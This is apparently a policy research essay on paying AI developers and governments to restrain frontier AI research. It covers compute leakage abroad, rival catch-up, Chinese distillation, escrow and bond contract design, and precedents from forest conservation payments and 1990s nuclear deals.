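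So far, AI talent has mostly moved to the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian writes that Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute for trying out new ideas. She concludes that the US would not lose enough talent during a slowdown to matter.

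Her evidence comes from years when American companies were expanding as fast as they could. A restraint payment would take away one of the attractions she lists, plentiful compute for experiments. A Shanghai investor in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* fears that Chinese engineers will leave if they cannot get chips. American researchers might also leave, but they could join a nearby competitor that isn't being paid for restraint rather than move to Beijing.

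A contract could require the developer to keep its researchers employed on permitted work at their current pay, and the payer could cover the cost. The contract could also reduce the payment for each senior researcher who left for a competitor, which would give the company a reason to keep the work interesting. Paying departing staff to wait before joining a rival, as DeepMind has done in Britain, would be simpler, but California law rules out the usual noncompete agreements.

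### Compute in other countries

A developer that promised to use fewer chips in its own data centres could rent chips abroad. Chinese companies responded similarly to export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and a year later it stopped Chinese companies from ordering them through overseas affiliates. Many then rented computing power in foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

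ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign compute made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, and about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The Institute for Progress puts the overall share at nearly a quarter and adds that smuggled chips provide another fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article. Participants have reasons to hide this trade, so the estimates are uncertain, but both indicate that a restriction on where chips went did not cover a great deal of computing.

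A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is instead based on who uses the computing. A foreign data centre now needs an American licence to give Chinese companies more computing than a small cluster of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provides. The rule treats any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese as Chinese, and it also covers middlemen who knowingly serve such companies. People are already looking for ways round it. A consultant in the Hindustan Times article suggests that middlemen might lease computing in Japan or Kazakhstan, and the Chinese developer Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent in Europe.

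A restraint contract should likewise count the compute that a developer uses anywhere in the world, whether it owns the chips, rents them or benefits from them through an affiliate or contractor. It should also cover work that the developer receives as a finished product, such as training data that an outside company has generated with AI. Unlike the export authorities, the payer can demand the developer's contracts and bank records as a condition of payment. Cloud companies could confirm the figures. The developer could still deceive the payer, but it would need a supplier's help, and both would be taking a risk.

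### Rival developers

A freeze would keep today's leaders ahead, as smaller companies fear, only if it covered everyone. If a government paid only the leaders to hold back, smaller companies would benefit.

Suppose the leaders stop improving their models for T months, and the best company outside the agreement is G months behind and keeps moving at its usual speed. After G months it reaches the leaders' old position and starts to push the frontier itself. The payment has then delayed frontier progress by only G months, however long the leaders wait. For any T longer than G,

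leakage = 1 − G ÷ T.

If the follower is six months behind, none of a three-month pause leaks by this measure, but half of a one-year pause leaks. In practice the follower might speed up, because investors would back it and customers would switch to it, or slow down, because it would have less to copy. The measure also counts only progress at the frontier. A pause lets more companies reach the leaders' current level, which matters if the main fear is that criminals will misuse models that already exist.

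Price changes could help or hurt the leaders' rivals. If the leaders stopped buying chips for research, chips would become cheaper and their rivals could buy more of them. If the leaders instead used those chips to serve customers, AI services would become cheaper and their rivals would earn less. A contract could encourage the second outcome by requiring the developer to keep using its chips to serve customers and forbidding it to sell or lease them to other developers. It could also bar the developer from investing in a competitor or licensing unreleased research to one.

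These terms would slow rivals but not bind them. The payer could also offer the same contract to every developer within, say, six months of the leaders, and to others as they caught up. That would cost more and might attract companies that wanted only the money. A law limiting all developers would be equivalent to the Dutch cap on livestock.

### How China would respond

ChinaTalk argues in its December 2026 analysis that Chinese developers rely so much on American progress that China might not carry on at full speed if America slowed down.

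The analysis starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. It suggests that the true gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months if China had no American help. It attributes the smaller actual gap largely to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one, and estimates that this saves Chinese companies about six and a half months.

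ChinaTalk calls the wider effect "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Besides distilling, followers can buy training data that was expensive a few months earlier, copy techniques that American companies have shown to work, and steal secrets. All of these would help less if the leader slowed down.

The 13-month estimate gives a rough idea of how much a cap on research compute would shorten the lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. Cutting capabilities research from 64% of compute to 15%, as in the earlier example of a cap, is slightly more than two halvings and would remove about seven of the 13 months. If drafting still recovered half of the remaining lead, the visible gap would shrink from about seven months to three. This assumes that the relationship between compute and lead holds for research compute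 alone, which nobody has tested. The result fits ChinaTalk's view that such limits would probably shrink the lead without eliminating it.

AI Futures Project estimates that America currently leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped completely. These figures imply that Chinese developers would move at only a third to two-thirds of their usual speed while catching up. The table applies the formula for followers to three estimates of how long catching up would take.

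| Time China needs to catch up | Leakage from a 6-month American halt | From a 1-year halt | From a 2-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 7 months | 0% | 42% | 71% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Recent events give some support to the idea that China depends on American help. Z.ai's next flagship model fell behind schedule in November 2026, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its latest model, Kimi K3.

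The same events also weaken the case for relying on drafting in future. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but they will also be getting less American help, so an American slowdown would slow them by less than the older figures suggest. The longer lead would still give America more time.

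Others think the lead is much shorter. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and says it shrank while America was tightening its export controls. On that estimate, a six-week delay would use up about half the lead or more, compared with a fifth of a seven-month lead. But the American and British governments assessed Kimi K3 as probably closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Both estimates could be accurate, because developers can be close on popular tests and further apart on difficult tasks. A payer worried about cyberattacks should give more weight to the government assessment.

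China could also become less dependent over time. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo said 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. The estimates above describe 2026, and a slowdown that lasted several years would give Chinese chipmakers time to improve. Drafting also helps only a developer that is behind, so an American halt would take nothing more away from a Chinese company that had caught up.

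On balance, the evidence supports ChinaTalk's view if the slowdown lasts only a few months. Even the opponents' estimate allows for a six-week delay, and the more careful measurements put the lead at about half a year. For a halt of a year or more, the answer depends on how much Chinese developers would slow down, which no country has yet tested.

Without an agreement that also binds China, contract terms can limit this route only indirectly. The payer could use short-term contracts and require the developer to protect its models and methods from theft and distillation while it held back. The payer could also release the developer from its promise if independent testers found that a foreign model had come within an agreed distance of the American frontier. Choosing that distance in advance would be difficult. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable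 with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer.

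## Keeping both sides to the bargain over time

Even under a well-written contract, a seller may break its promise after being paid, or the payer may stop paying once the seller has held back. A county that buys an easement faces little risk of this, because the deed restricts the land even if the owner later changes their mind. Nothing similar binds an AI developer to a promise about its research, so the contract has to make compliance the better choice throughout its term.

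### When cheating pays

A seller has a reason to comply as long as

q × L > G,

where q is the chance that the payer detects cheating, L is what the seller would then lose, and G is what it gains by cheating. L consists of future payments plus any penalty. But if detection ends the contract, the seller can go back to its usual work, so L is smaller by whatever the remaining months of restraint would have cost it.

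A hypothetical contract pays a developer $100 million a month to hold back for a year, which costs the developer $90 million a month. At any time, the developer could run one secret project worth $300 million, with a 50% chance that auditors would detect it. The developer will comply only if detection would cost it more than $600 million ($300 million ÷ 0.5). The table shows how much detection would cost it at three points in the year, assuming that no court would make it return money it already has.

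| Payment terms | Loss if caught at the start | After 6 months | After 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in advance | −$1,080 million | −$540 million | −$90 million |
| $100 million at the end of each month | $120 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| Everything at the end of the year | $120 million | $660 million | $1,110 million |
| Monthly payments and a $600 million bond | $720 million | $660 million | $610 million |

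If the developer is paid in advance, it would do better to walk away openly than to comply, because it would keep the $1.2 billion and no longer bear the cost of holding back.

Monthly payments are not much better, because a developer that breaks the agreement loses only the $10 million a month by which the price exceeds its costs. That margin is its information rent. If the payer bargains the price down to the developer's reserve price, the developer loses almost nothing by breaking the agreement.

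Payment in arrears, made after the restraint has happened, deters cheating better as the year goes on. In the early months the developer would still gain by cheating. By the sixth month it has already borne enough of the cost of restraint that it would lose more by forfeiting the final payment than it would gain from the secret project.

A returnable bond, a deposit the seller gets back if it keeps its promise, closes that gap from the first day. The less likely auditors are to detect a violation, the larger the bond has to be. If they had only a 10% chance of noticing the project, the developer would need to have more than $3 billion at stake.

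Both arrangements expose the seller to a payer that withholds money unfairly. Escrow reduces that risk, because an independent party holds the money and releases it when auditors confirm compliance. Auditors can still make mistakes, however. A 5% chance of wrongly losing a $600 million bond is an expected loss of $30 million, which the developer would add to its price. Forfeited bonds should go to someone other than the payer, so that the payer doesn't profit from finding a breach.

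### The oil Ecuador offered to leave in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered never to extract the oil under part of Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries shared the cost. The oil was worth an estimated $7.2 billion at that year's prices. Ecuador wanted $3.6 billion by 2023, half the revenue it would forgo, according to the *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013) from UNDP, the United Nations' development agency. UNDP ran the fund, which would spend the money on renewable energy, conservation and social programs.

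The fund opened in August 2010. Two years later it held $5.45 million, with firm commitments for another $61 million. When Correa cancelled the offer in August 2013, contributions had reached $13.3 million, or 0.37% of the target, according to Ecuador Times' *The Government will reimburse Yasuni taxpayers exceeding $ 50,000* (2013). "The world has failed us," Correa said in a televised address, although an article published by the campaign group Amazon Watch noted that preparations for a U-turn had long been under way. Drilling began in 2016.

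Every country would have shared the climate benefit no matter who paid, so each had a reason to let others pay. Harstad's hostage model likewise predicts that more potential buyers make conservation less likely.

Contributors also had reason to doubt the promise. Those who gave more than $50,000 received a certificate that guaranteed repayment if the deal failed. But the fund was meant to spend the money on projects such as hydroelectric plants, so repayment would have depended on the same government that had just decided to drill.

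Drilling an oil field can't be hidden, so the chance of detection, q, was close to 1. But by 2013 the penalty for drilling was at most $13.3 million, while the oil was worth billions. Having to return the full $3.6 billion might have deterred drilling, since extraction costs would have taken part of the revenue.

In August 2023 Ecuadorians voted in a referendum to stop drilling in the block. About 59% of those who chose yes or no were in favour, and the government then had a year to withdraw. The wells were already producing by the time of the vote. Still, voters accepted a restraint without payment after foreign governments had declined to pay for it, which suggests that a country's reserve price depends on who is deciding.

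Ecuador kept the oil in the ground for six years while it waited for money, but it received little. An AI developer that paused while a government was still seeking funds would take the same risk, so it should insist that the full sum be in escrow before it pauses.

### What happened in Guyana

In 2009 Norway offered Guyana, a small South American country that is about 85% rainforest, up to $250 million to keep deforestation low until 2015, and it did pay. *Guyana*, from Norway's Ministry of the Environment, explains that each payment was for the previous year's results. Payments shrank gradually if annual forest loss rose above 0.056% and stopped if it reached 0.1%.

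As with a sliding payment for test scores, Guyana still had a reason to limit further forest loss after passing the first threshold. Its official deforestation rate reached 0.079% in 2012, according to Kaieteur News (2019). If the payment fell in a straight line between the two thresholds, that rate would have cost the country about half of that year's payment.

Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019), in *Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss*, estimated the payments' effect by using satellite data to compare tree loss in Guyana with that in a synthetic control, like those West and colleagues built for forest projects. They built the control from other heavily forested countries with little deforestation, including Suriname and Gabon, and accounted for mining profits, farming and population.

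From 2010 to 2015, Guyana lost 35% less tree cover than the synthetic Guyana used for comparison, which kept 12.8 million tons of carbon dioxide out of the air. High gold prices were driving miners into forests across the region, and the payments appear to have weakened the effect of those prices in Guyana. Norway had paid about $150 million by the end of 2016, or roughly $12 a ton if the estimate is right, although some of the money rewarded better forest management rather than low deforestation.

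Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD payments stopped* (2019) reports that tree loss more than doubled after 2015, when the payments were due to end, and overtook that of the synthetic Guyana. Roopsind suspected that the end of the payments was one cause but could not say exactly why the loss rose.

Guyana's government disputed the rise. Its forestry commission used sharper satellite images and found that deforestation had fallen slightly, to 0.050% a year in 2015 and 2016 and 0.048% in 2017. The data that Roopsind and colleagues used do not separate clearing by people from natural losses, and a severe El Niño damaged forests across South America in 2016. By 2018 losses were low in both sets of data.

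Norway also extended the partnership beyond 2015, subject to approval each year, and commissioned DNV GL's *Verification of Interim REDD+ Performance indicators under the Guyana-Norway REDD+ partnership* (2018) to check the results for 2015 and 2016. Guyana could therefore still expect to earn payments in the first year of the supposed rebound.

The payments may not have caused the earlier fall either. Tim Laing, an economist quoted by Mongabay, pointed out that little of the money was spent inside Guyana while the scheme ran, so it is unclear how it could have changed what miners did. On balance, the study is reasonable evidence that Norway's payments helped and weak evidence that ending them caused a surge. But Roopsind and colleagues' more modest conclusion, that protection is not guaranteed without continued payments, holds whatever happened in 2016, because Guyana had promised nothing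 beyond the end of the deal.

Norway later agreed to stricter terms with Gabon. Norway pays $10 for each ton by which Gabon's emissions fall below a recent average, and only after the reduction has been verified, according to AFP's *Paying countries not to chop down forests works, study shows* (2019).

### Renting restraint or buying it for good

A payer could buy restraint permanently, as counties do with farmland, so that it no longer depends on continued payments. But the upfront price is high. If restraint costs a seller c a year and the interest rate is i, the seller needs a single payment of c ÷ i to give up the activity forever. At $100 million a year and 5% interest, that is $2 billion.

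A payer that worries about AI may need the restraint only until researchers have made more capable systems safe. If there is a chance h each year that they succeed, renting the restraint until then costs, on average and in today's money,

c ÷ (i + h).

If h is 20% a year, that is $400 million. The permanent purchase costs five times as much, and the extra $1.6 billion pays for years when nobody expects to need the restraint. The payer could try to sell the right back once the danger had passed, but the original developer might be the only buyer and could hold out for a low price.

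Buying development rights permanently suits farmland because a housing estate is almost impossible to undo and a county's reasons for wanting open land are unlikely to disappear. A permanent deal would also suit a payer that thought people should never build certain kinds of AI. Renting restraint for a fixed term suits other payers better, but at each renewal the seller can demand more or the payer can stop paying. The agreement also needs rules for what happens when the restraint ends.

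### Less time to respond

A long agreement may become harder to enforce even if everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower, that both pause capabilities research while their stocks of chips keep growing. The follower starts six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its progress from copying the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover the cheating and respond.

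In the model, compute doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts later in the pause has more chips and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

The leader's only penalty is to restart the race. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if they race. Cheating gains a country 0.7, and being caught costs it the difference between 3.2 and 1.0, or 2.2. The compliance condition then requires a detection chance of at least 32% (0.7 ÷ 2.2). As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to reach the same 32%, and this costs more:

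| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so the agreement is worth having only until monitoring costs more than that, which happens after 18.9 months. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could never start if it cost twice as much. If both countries also committed to do the same safety research, subject to inspection, cooperation would be more valuable and the original 18.9 months would extend to 25.5.

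The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, and he writes that no evidence guides some of them. He also treats the follower as the winner as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. Yet in his simulation of a 36-month pause, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. The agreement therefore needs this much monitoring only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for a cyberattack. The direction of the effect is more certain than the dates, because it depends on little more than a growing stock of chips.

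Threatening to restart a dangerous race may not be credible, either. When Gan replaces his milder figures with the scenario's risks, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after it has caught the follower cheating. With these figures, the agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A forfeited bond would be a more believable penalty, because nobody has to resume dangerous research to collect it.

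Gan's model is about governments, but a similar problem would arise in a contract with a company. A developer that switches its chips from research to serving customers still has them, and if it keeps buying more, a secret project could get further between audits. The payer would have to audit more often, ask for a larger bond or limit the developer's chip purchases.

### Deciding when a limit should end

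*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys arms-control and environmental treaties and finds that none specifies what must happen for the whole treaty to end because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a country can leave early. The paper considers how an agreement that caps the compute used to train AI could do better.

A fixed end date is easy to verify, and treaties often use one. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons, was to last 15 years. But AI developers who were confident the limit would lapse could spend its last months preparing to resume at full speed, whether or not the danger had passed.

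Conditions tied to the danger itself would be more accurate but harder to judge. A council of experts could decide when safety research had advanced far enough, though governments might disagree with its verdict. The parties could instead wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. A quiet period with today's systems would also be poor evidence about the safety of much more capable ones.

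Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them by the end, they could extend the term by two years or let it lapse. The cap would then rise in steps. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That is roughly how long the fastest builders have needed for a frontier data centre, so members could stay ahead of an outsider that had just acquired the chips. Withdrawal clauses can also cause disputes, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's did when North Korea withdrew.

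A five-year term would be far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example and would probably need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on how many chips each side could accumulate.

In a paid contract, money would also affect the decision to end the limit. The payer could save money by declaring the danger over, while a developer that was paid more than its reserve price would want the payments to continue. Neither should make the decision alone, so an organisation like the one Finke proposes would be useful here too.

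### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

A common objection is that a pause only postpones progress and then releases it all at once. The Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* explains the reasoning in its account of a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. A pause in training might slow the search for better methods a little, but it would not slow improvements in hardware. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use all the accumulated advances. Gradual progress seems safer because people can find and fix problems in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

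A longer pause produces a larger jump. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a company will have about 17% more compute after a six-week pause than it had at the start, and 16 times as much after a two-year pause.

One reply is that the time gained would reduce the risk by more than the jump would increase it. In Gan's simulations compute grows throughout the pause, so the results already account for the stored progress, and the chance of catastrophe still falls. It is 80% if both countries race, 27% if both first pause for a year and do safety research, and 7% if they pause for two. But Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. He also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without the second assumption, a two-year pause only reduces the risk from 99% to 79%.

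The AI Futures Project and some others in the debate wanted the extra time to come late, just before AI became dangerous, but perhaps nobody will recognise that moment when it comes.

Another reply is to release the stored progress slowly. If a developer's stock of compute doubles every six months, then after a two-year pause it could have 16 times the compute that its cap allows. If the cap then doubled every three months while the stock kept growing at the same rate, the cap would catch up after another two years. During that time, the compute in use would grow at twice the normal rate instead of jumping sixteenfold in a day. The payer would have to keep paying for part of the restraint for those two years, and better methods could still cause smaller jumps.

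The objection is strongest against a long pause that covers only large training runs and ends on a fixed date. It is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks, or against a broader research limit that the payer relaxes in steps.

### A payment schedule

For the invented $1.2 billion contract, all this suggests a one-year rental with money at stake on both sides:

| When | Payer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
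| Before the restraint starts | Puts $1.2 billion in escrow | Puts a $600 million bond in escrow |
| Each month, after an audit | Releases $90 million and holds back $10 million | Keeps to the full limit |
| Four months before the end | Deposits the money for another year, or announces that the limit will end | Agrees to renew, or prepares for a gradual return |
| After the year, if nobody renews | Pays a smaller monthly sum as the limit rises in steps | Keeps to each step |
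| After the last step | Releases the $120 million held back | Gets its bond back |

The monthly $90 million covers what restraint costs the developer. The money held back grows by $10 million a month, as fast as the remaining gain from the contract shrinks, so the developer would lose $720 million whenever in the year auditors caught it. That is more than the $600 million needed to deter the secret project. For a small overrun, the contract could reduce the monthly payment on a sliding scale, as Norway's did, and take the bond only for deliberate cheating.

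An independent body would decide whether the danger still justified the limit, but the payer could decline to renew. If the payer did renew for a second year, it would need more frequent audits or a larger bond, because the developer would have more chips to cheat with.

The chance of detection is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has yet audited an AI developer under a contract like this. If the true chance were 30% instead of 50%, the developer would need to have more than $1 billion at stake, and the bond would have to rise from $600 million to more than $880 million.

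## Payments between states: nuclear precedents and AI

When a government pays a company for restraint, a court can enforce the contract and an escrow agent can hold the bond, but courts can rarely enforce a deal between two governments. Several governments still made such deals in the 1990s, covering nuclear weapons and the people who knew how to build them. These are the closest precedents for paying another country to limit its AI development.

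### North Korea's plutonium freeze

In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon and two larger ones under construction. American officials believed it had already used the small one to make plutonium for weapons. In the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea promised to freeze all three reactors and the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel, and eventually to dismantle them. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two light-water reactors by about 2003, and for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. Light-water reactors also produce plutonium, but it is harder to divert unnoticed. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for most of the construction.

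The oil made up for lost electricity. The three frozen reactors had a planned capacity of 255 megawatts, so they could have generated at most about 2.2 terawatt-hours a year. Burning 500,000 tonnes of oil in a power station generates roughly 2 terawatt-hours. But two of the reactors were unfinished, so the payers were compensating North Korea for electricity it was not about to produce. They mainly wanted to prevent plutonium production, and the oil was cheap for that purpose. The United States spent roughly $400 million on the whole arrangement.

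Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, stayed at Yongbyon to check the freeze. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium production until much of the first new reactor was complete, but it would not receive the reactor's key nuclear parts until it had given that account.

Neither side fully kept its commitments. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, which often came late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

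The freeze covered a list of plutonium facilities. Enrichment came under an earlier agreement between the two Koreas, which the framework committed North Korea to carrying out but provided no way to verify. North Korea might have pursued enrichment even without the deal, but a contract covering only large training runs would leave the same gap.

Still, North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and the two larger reactors never ran. Its economy was collapsing, so the country might not have finished the reactors anyway.

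### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the third-largest arsenal in the world. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to send them to Russia for dismantling. Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would help pay to dismantle the missiles and their silos. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

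Russia and Ukraine exchanged fuel for warheads in stages. In the first ten months, Russia was to deliver 100 tonnes of fuel while Ukraine handed over at least 200 warheads, so either country could stop if the other fell behind. Ukrainian observers could check the dismantling in Russia. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

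The exchange of goods worked. The promise about borders failed because Ukraine had irreversibly completed its side of the bargain by 1996, while Russia had to keep its promise indefinitely and had put up no collateral that it would lose by breaking it. The other signatories had not promised to defend Ukraine. They had promised to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine.

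However, Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine would have had to spend heavily to take control of the weapons and maintain them. The least compensation Ukraine would accept was therefore probably worth much less than a working arsenal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) lists help with civilian nuclear power among the reasons Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons.

### Paying weapons scientists

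The Soviet collapse also left thousands of weapons scientists with little or no pay, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994, and a sister centre opened in Kyiv. Scientists proposed civilian projects, and the centres paid grants directly to the people who worked on them.

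The centres could audit a project's accounts, time sheets and results. But many scientists kept their jobs at their old institutes and worked on the grants part-time, and the centres could not monitor their other work. The grants were therefore better suited to keeping scientists from going abroad than to stopping weapons work at home. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

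Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) to test whether Western grants made a difference. About one in five said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Russian grants had no such effect.

That last finding helps answer the objection that scientists good enough to win grants have better options at home anyway. If this were the whole explanation, Russian grants should have shown the same pattern. But scientists who already disliked the idea of working for Iran may also have been more willing to apply to a Western programme. And scientists who said they would consider a job might not have taken it. The survey is reasonable evidence that the grants changed attitudes, but weaker evidence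 that they stopped anyone from leaving.

Such a programme can be worthwhile even if most recipients would have stayed anyway, as with the forest payments in Uganda. If grants to 100 scientists reduced the number who would consider leaving from 20 to 10, the payer would fund ten grants for each scientist whose mind was changed. At a hypothetical $5,000 a year per grant, that would cost $50,000 a year, which is very little to keep a weapons expert out of a hostile programme.

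Paying AI researchers would cost more than paying the Soviet scientists did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The paper's notes estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They cite the science centres as a precedent for tracking such people and for offering them incentives as well as penalties. Paying all 5,000 an assumed $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, less than a third of the estimate given earlier for delaying one company's training run by six weeks. But unlike the Soviet scientists, who had lost their livelihoods, many AI researchers would have to give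 up very good jobs.

### Being paid not to sell

Ukraine's warheads were worth something to Russia and the United States, even though neither needed more of its own, because both wanted to be sure that nobody else got them. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) shows that a seller can use this fear to collect money from buyers who end up with nothing, and that the seller sometimes earns most by selling to nobody.

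Suppose a country has one weapon to sell and two rival neighbours, A and B. Owning the weapon is worth 10 to A and 8 to B. A loses 25 through fear and extra defence spending if B gets it, and B loses 30 if A does. The seller tells A that the weapon will go to B if A refuses to pay, and makes the same threat to B.

| What the seller does | A pays up to | B pays up to | Seller collects |
|---|---|---|---|
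| Sells to A | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Sells to B | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Sells to neither | 25 | 30 | 55 |

If A bought the weapon, A would gain 10 and B would lose 30, whereas if B bought it, B would gain 8 and A would lose 25. A will therefore pay 35 for the weapon, the 10 it gains plus the loss of 25 it avoids. If the seller sells to A, B pays nothing, since it will suffer whether it pays or not. But if the seller keeps the weapon, both neighbours will pay, A to avoid losing 25 and B to avoid losing 30. Selling to neither is the most profitable choice whenever a sale would hurt the other neighbour more than it helped the buyer, as either sale would here.

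The threat is believable because the seller would make money by carrying it out. The harder problem for the neighbours is that a seller that keeps the weapon can repeat the threat next year, so they should insist that it give the weapon up, as Ukraine did.

A country with an advanced AI model could try the same thing by offering the model's weights to two rivals and asking each to pay to keep them from the other. But the seller could copy the weights and secretly sell them to one rival while taking the other's money. Deleting the original would not prove that no copy remained. A payer would do better to prevent such a model from being built, without letting other countries learn that an alarming AI project earns money.

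### Sharing technology instead of money

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers a different kind of payment. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they can get help with civilian nuclear power. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of MIRI's draft, described access to nuclear power as a sort of compensation for the countries that go without the bomb.

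Stafford and Trager use a model of a technology race to ask why a leader might pay a laggard in knowledge rather than cash. A single payment in advance fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Yearly payments fail for a less obvious reason. Suppose racing is worth 10 a year to a laggard that is six months behind, and the leader offers it 12 a year to stay out. After a year without progress, the laggard is 18 months behind and its chance of winning has almost gone, so racing is now worth only 2. The leader has no more reason to pay 12. A laggard that sees this coming will not sign. (The numbers are invented, but the argument is theirs.)

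If the leader instead shares some of its discoveries, the laggard stays close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. Both also save the cost of making the same discoveries twice. Stafford and Trager find that such a pact can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

When the prize for winning is high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from the laggard and no need to share anything, while a laggard that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to give up.

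The difficulty with AI is finding something safe to share. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that experts disagree about whether sharing civilian nuclear technology did more harm than good, even though a power station is different from a bomb. Scher points out that the separation is weaker in AI, where more powerful systems are also more dangerous. A leading state that shared its training methods could give a lagging state the capability it was paying that state not to develop.

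Most proposals therefore focus on the benefits of AI. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggests that a group of countries regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and stop countries outside the group from undercutting them. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using control over compute as the basis for AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

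In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) divide what a country could receive into resources such as chips and data, access to finished AI systems, and a share of the proceeds. They suggest that a leading state could tie any of these to compliance with safety protocols. They also warn that sharing may spread dangerous capabilities, that powerful countries could use it to coerce weaker ones, and that it may be unnecessary if the market would spread the benefits anyway. The last problem limits what a payer can offer, because a country whose citizens can already buy ChatGPT subscriptions will not accept limits on its own developers in return for them.

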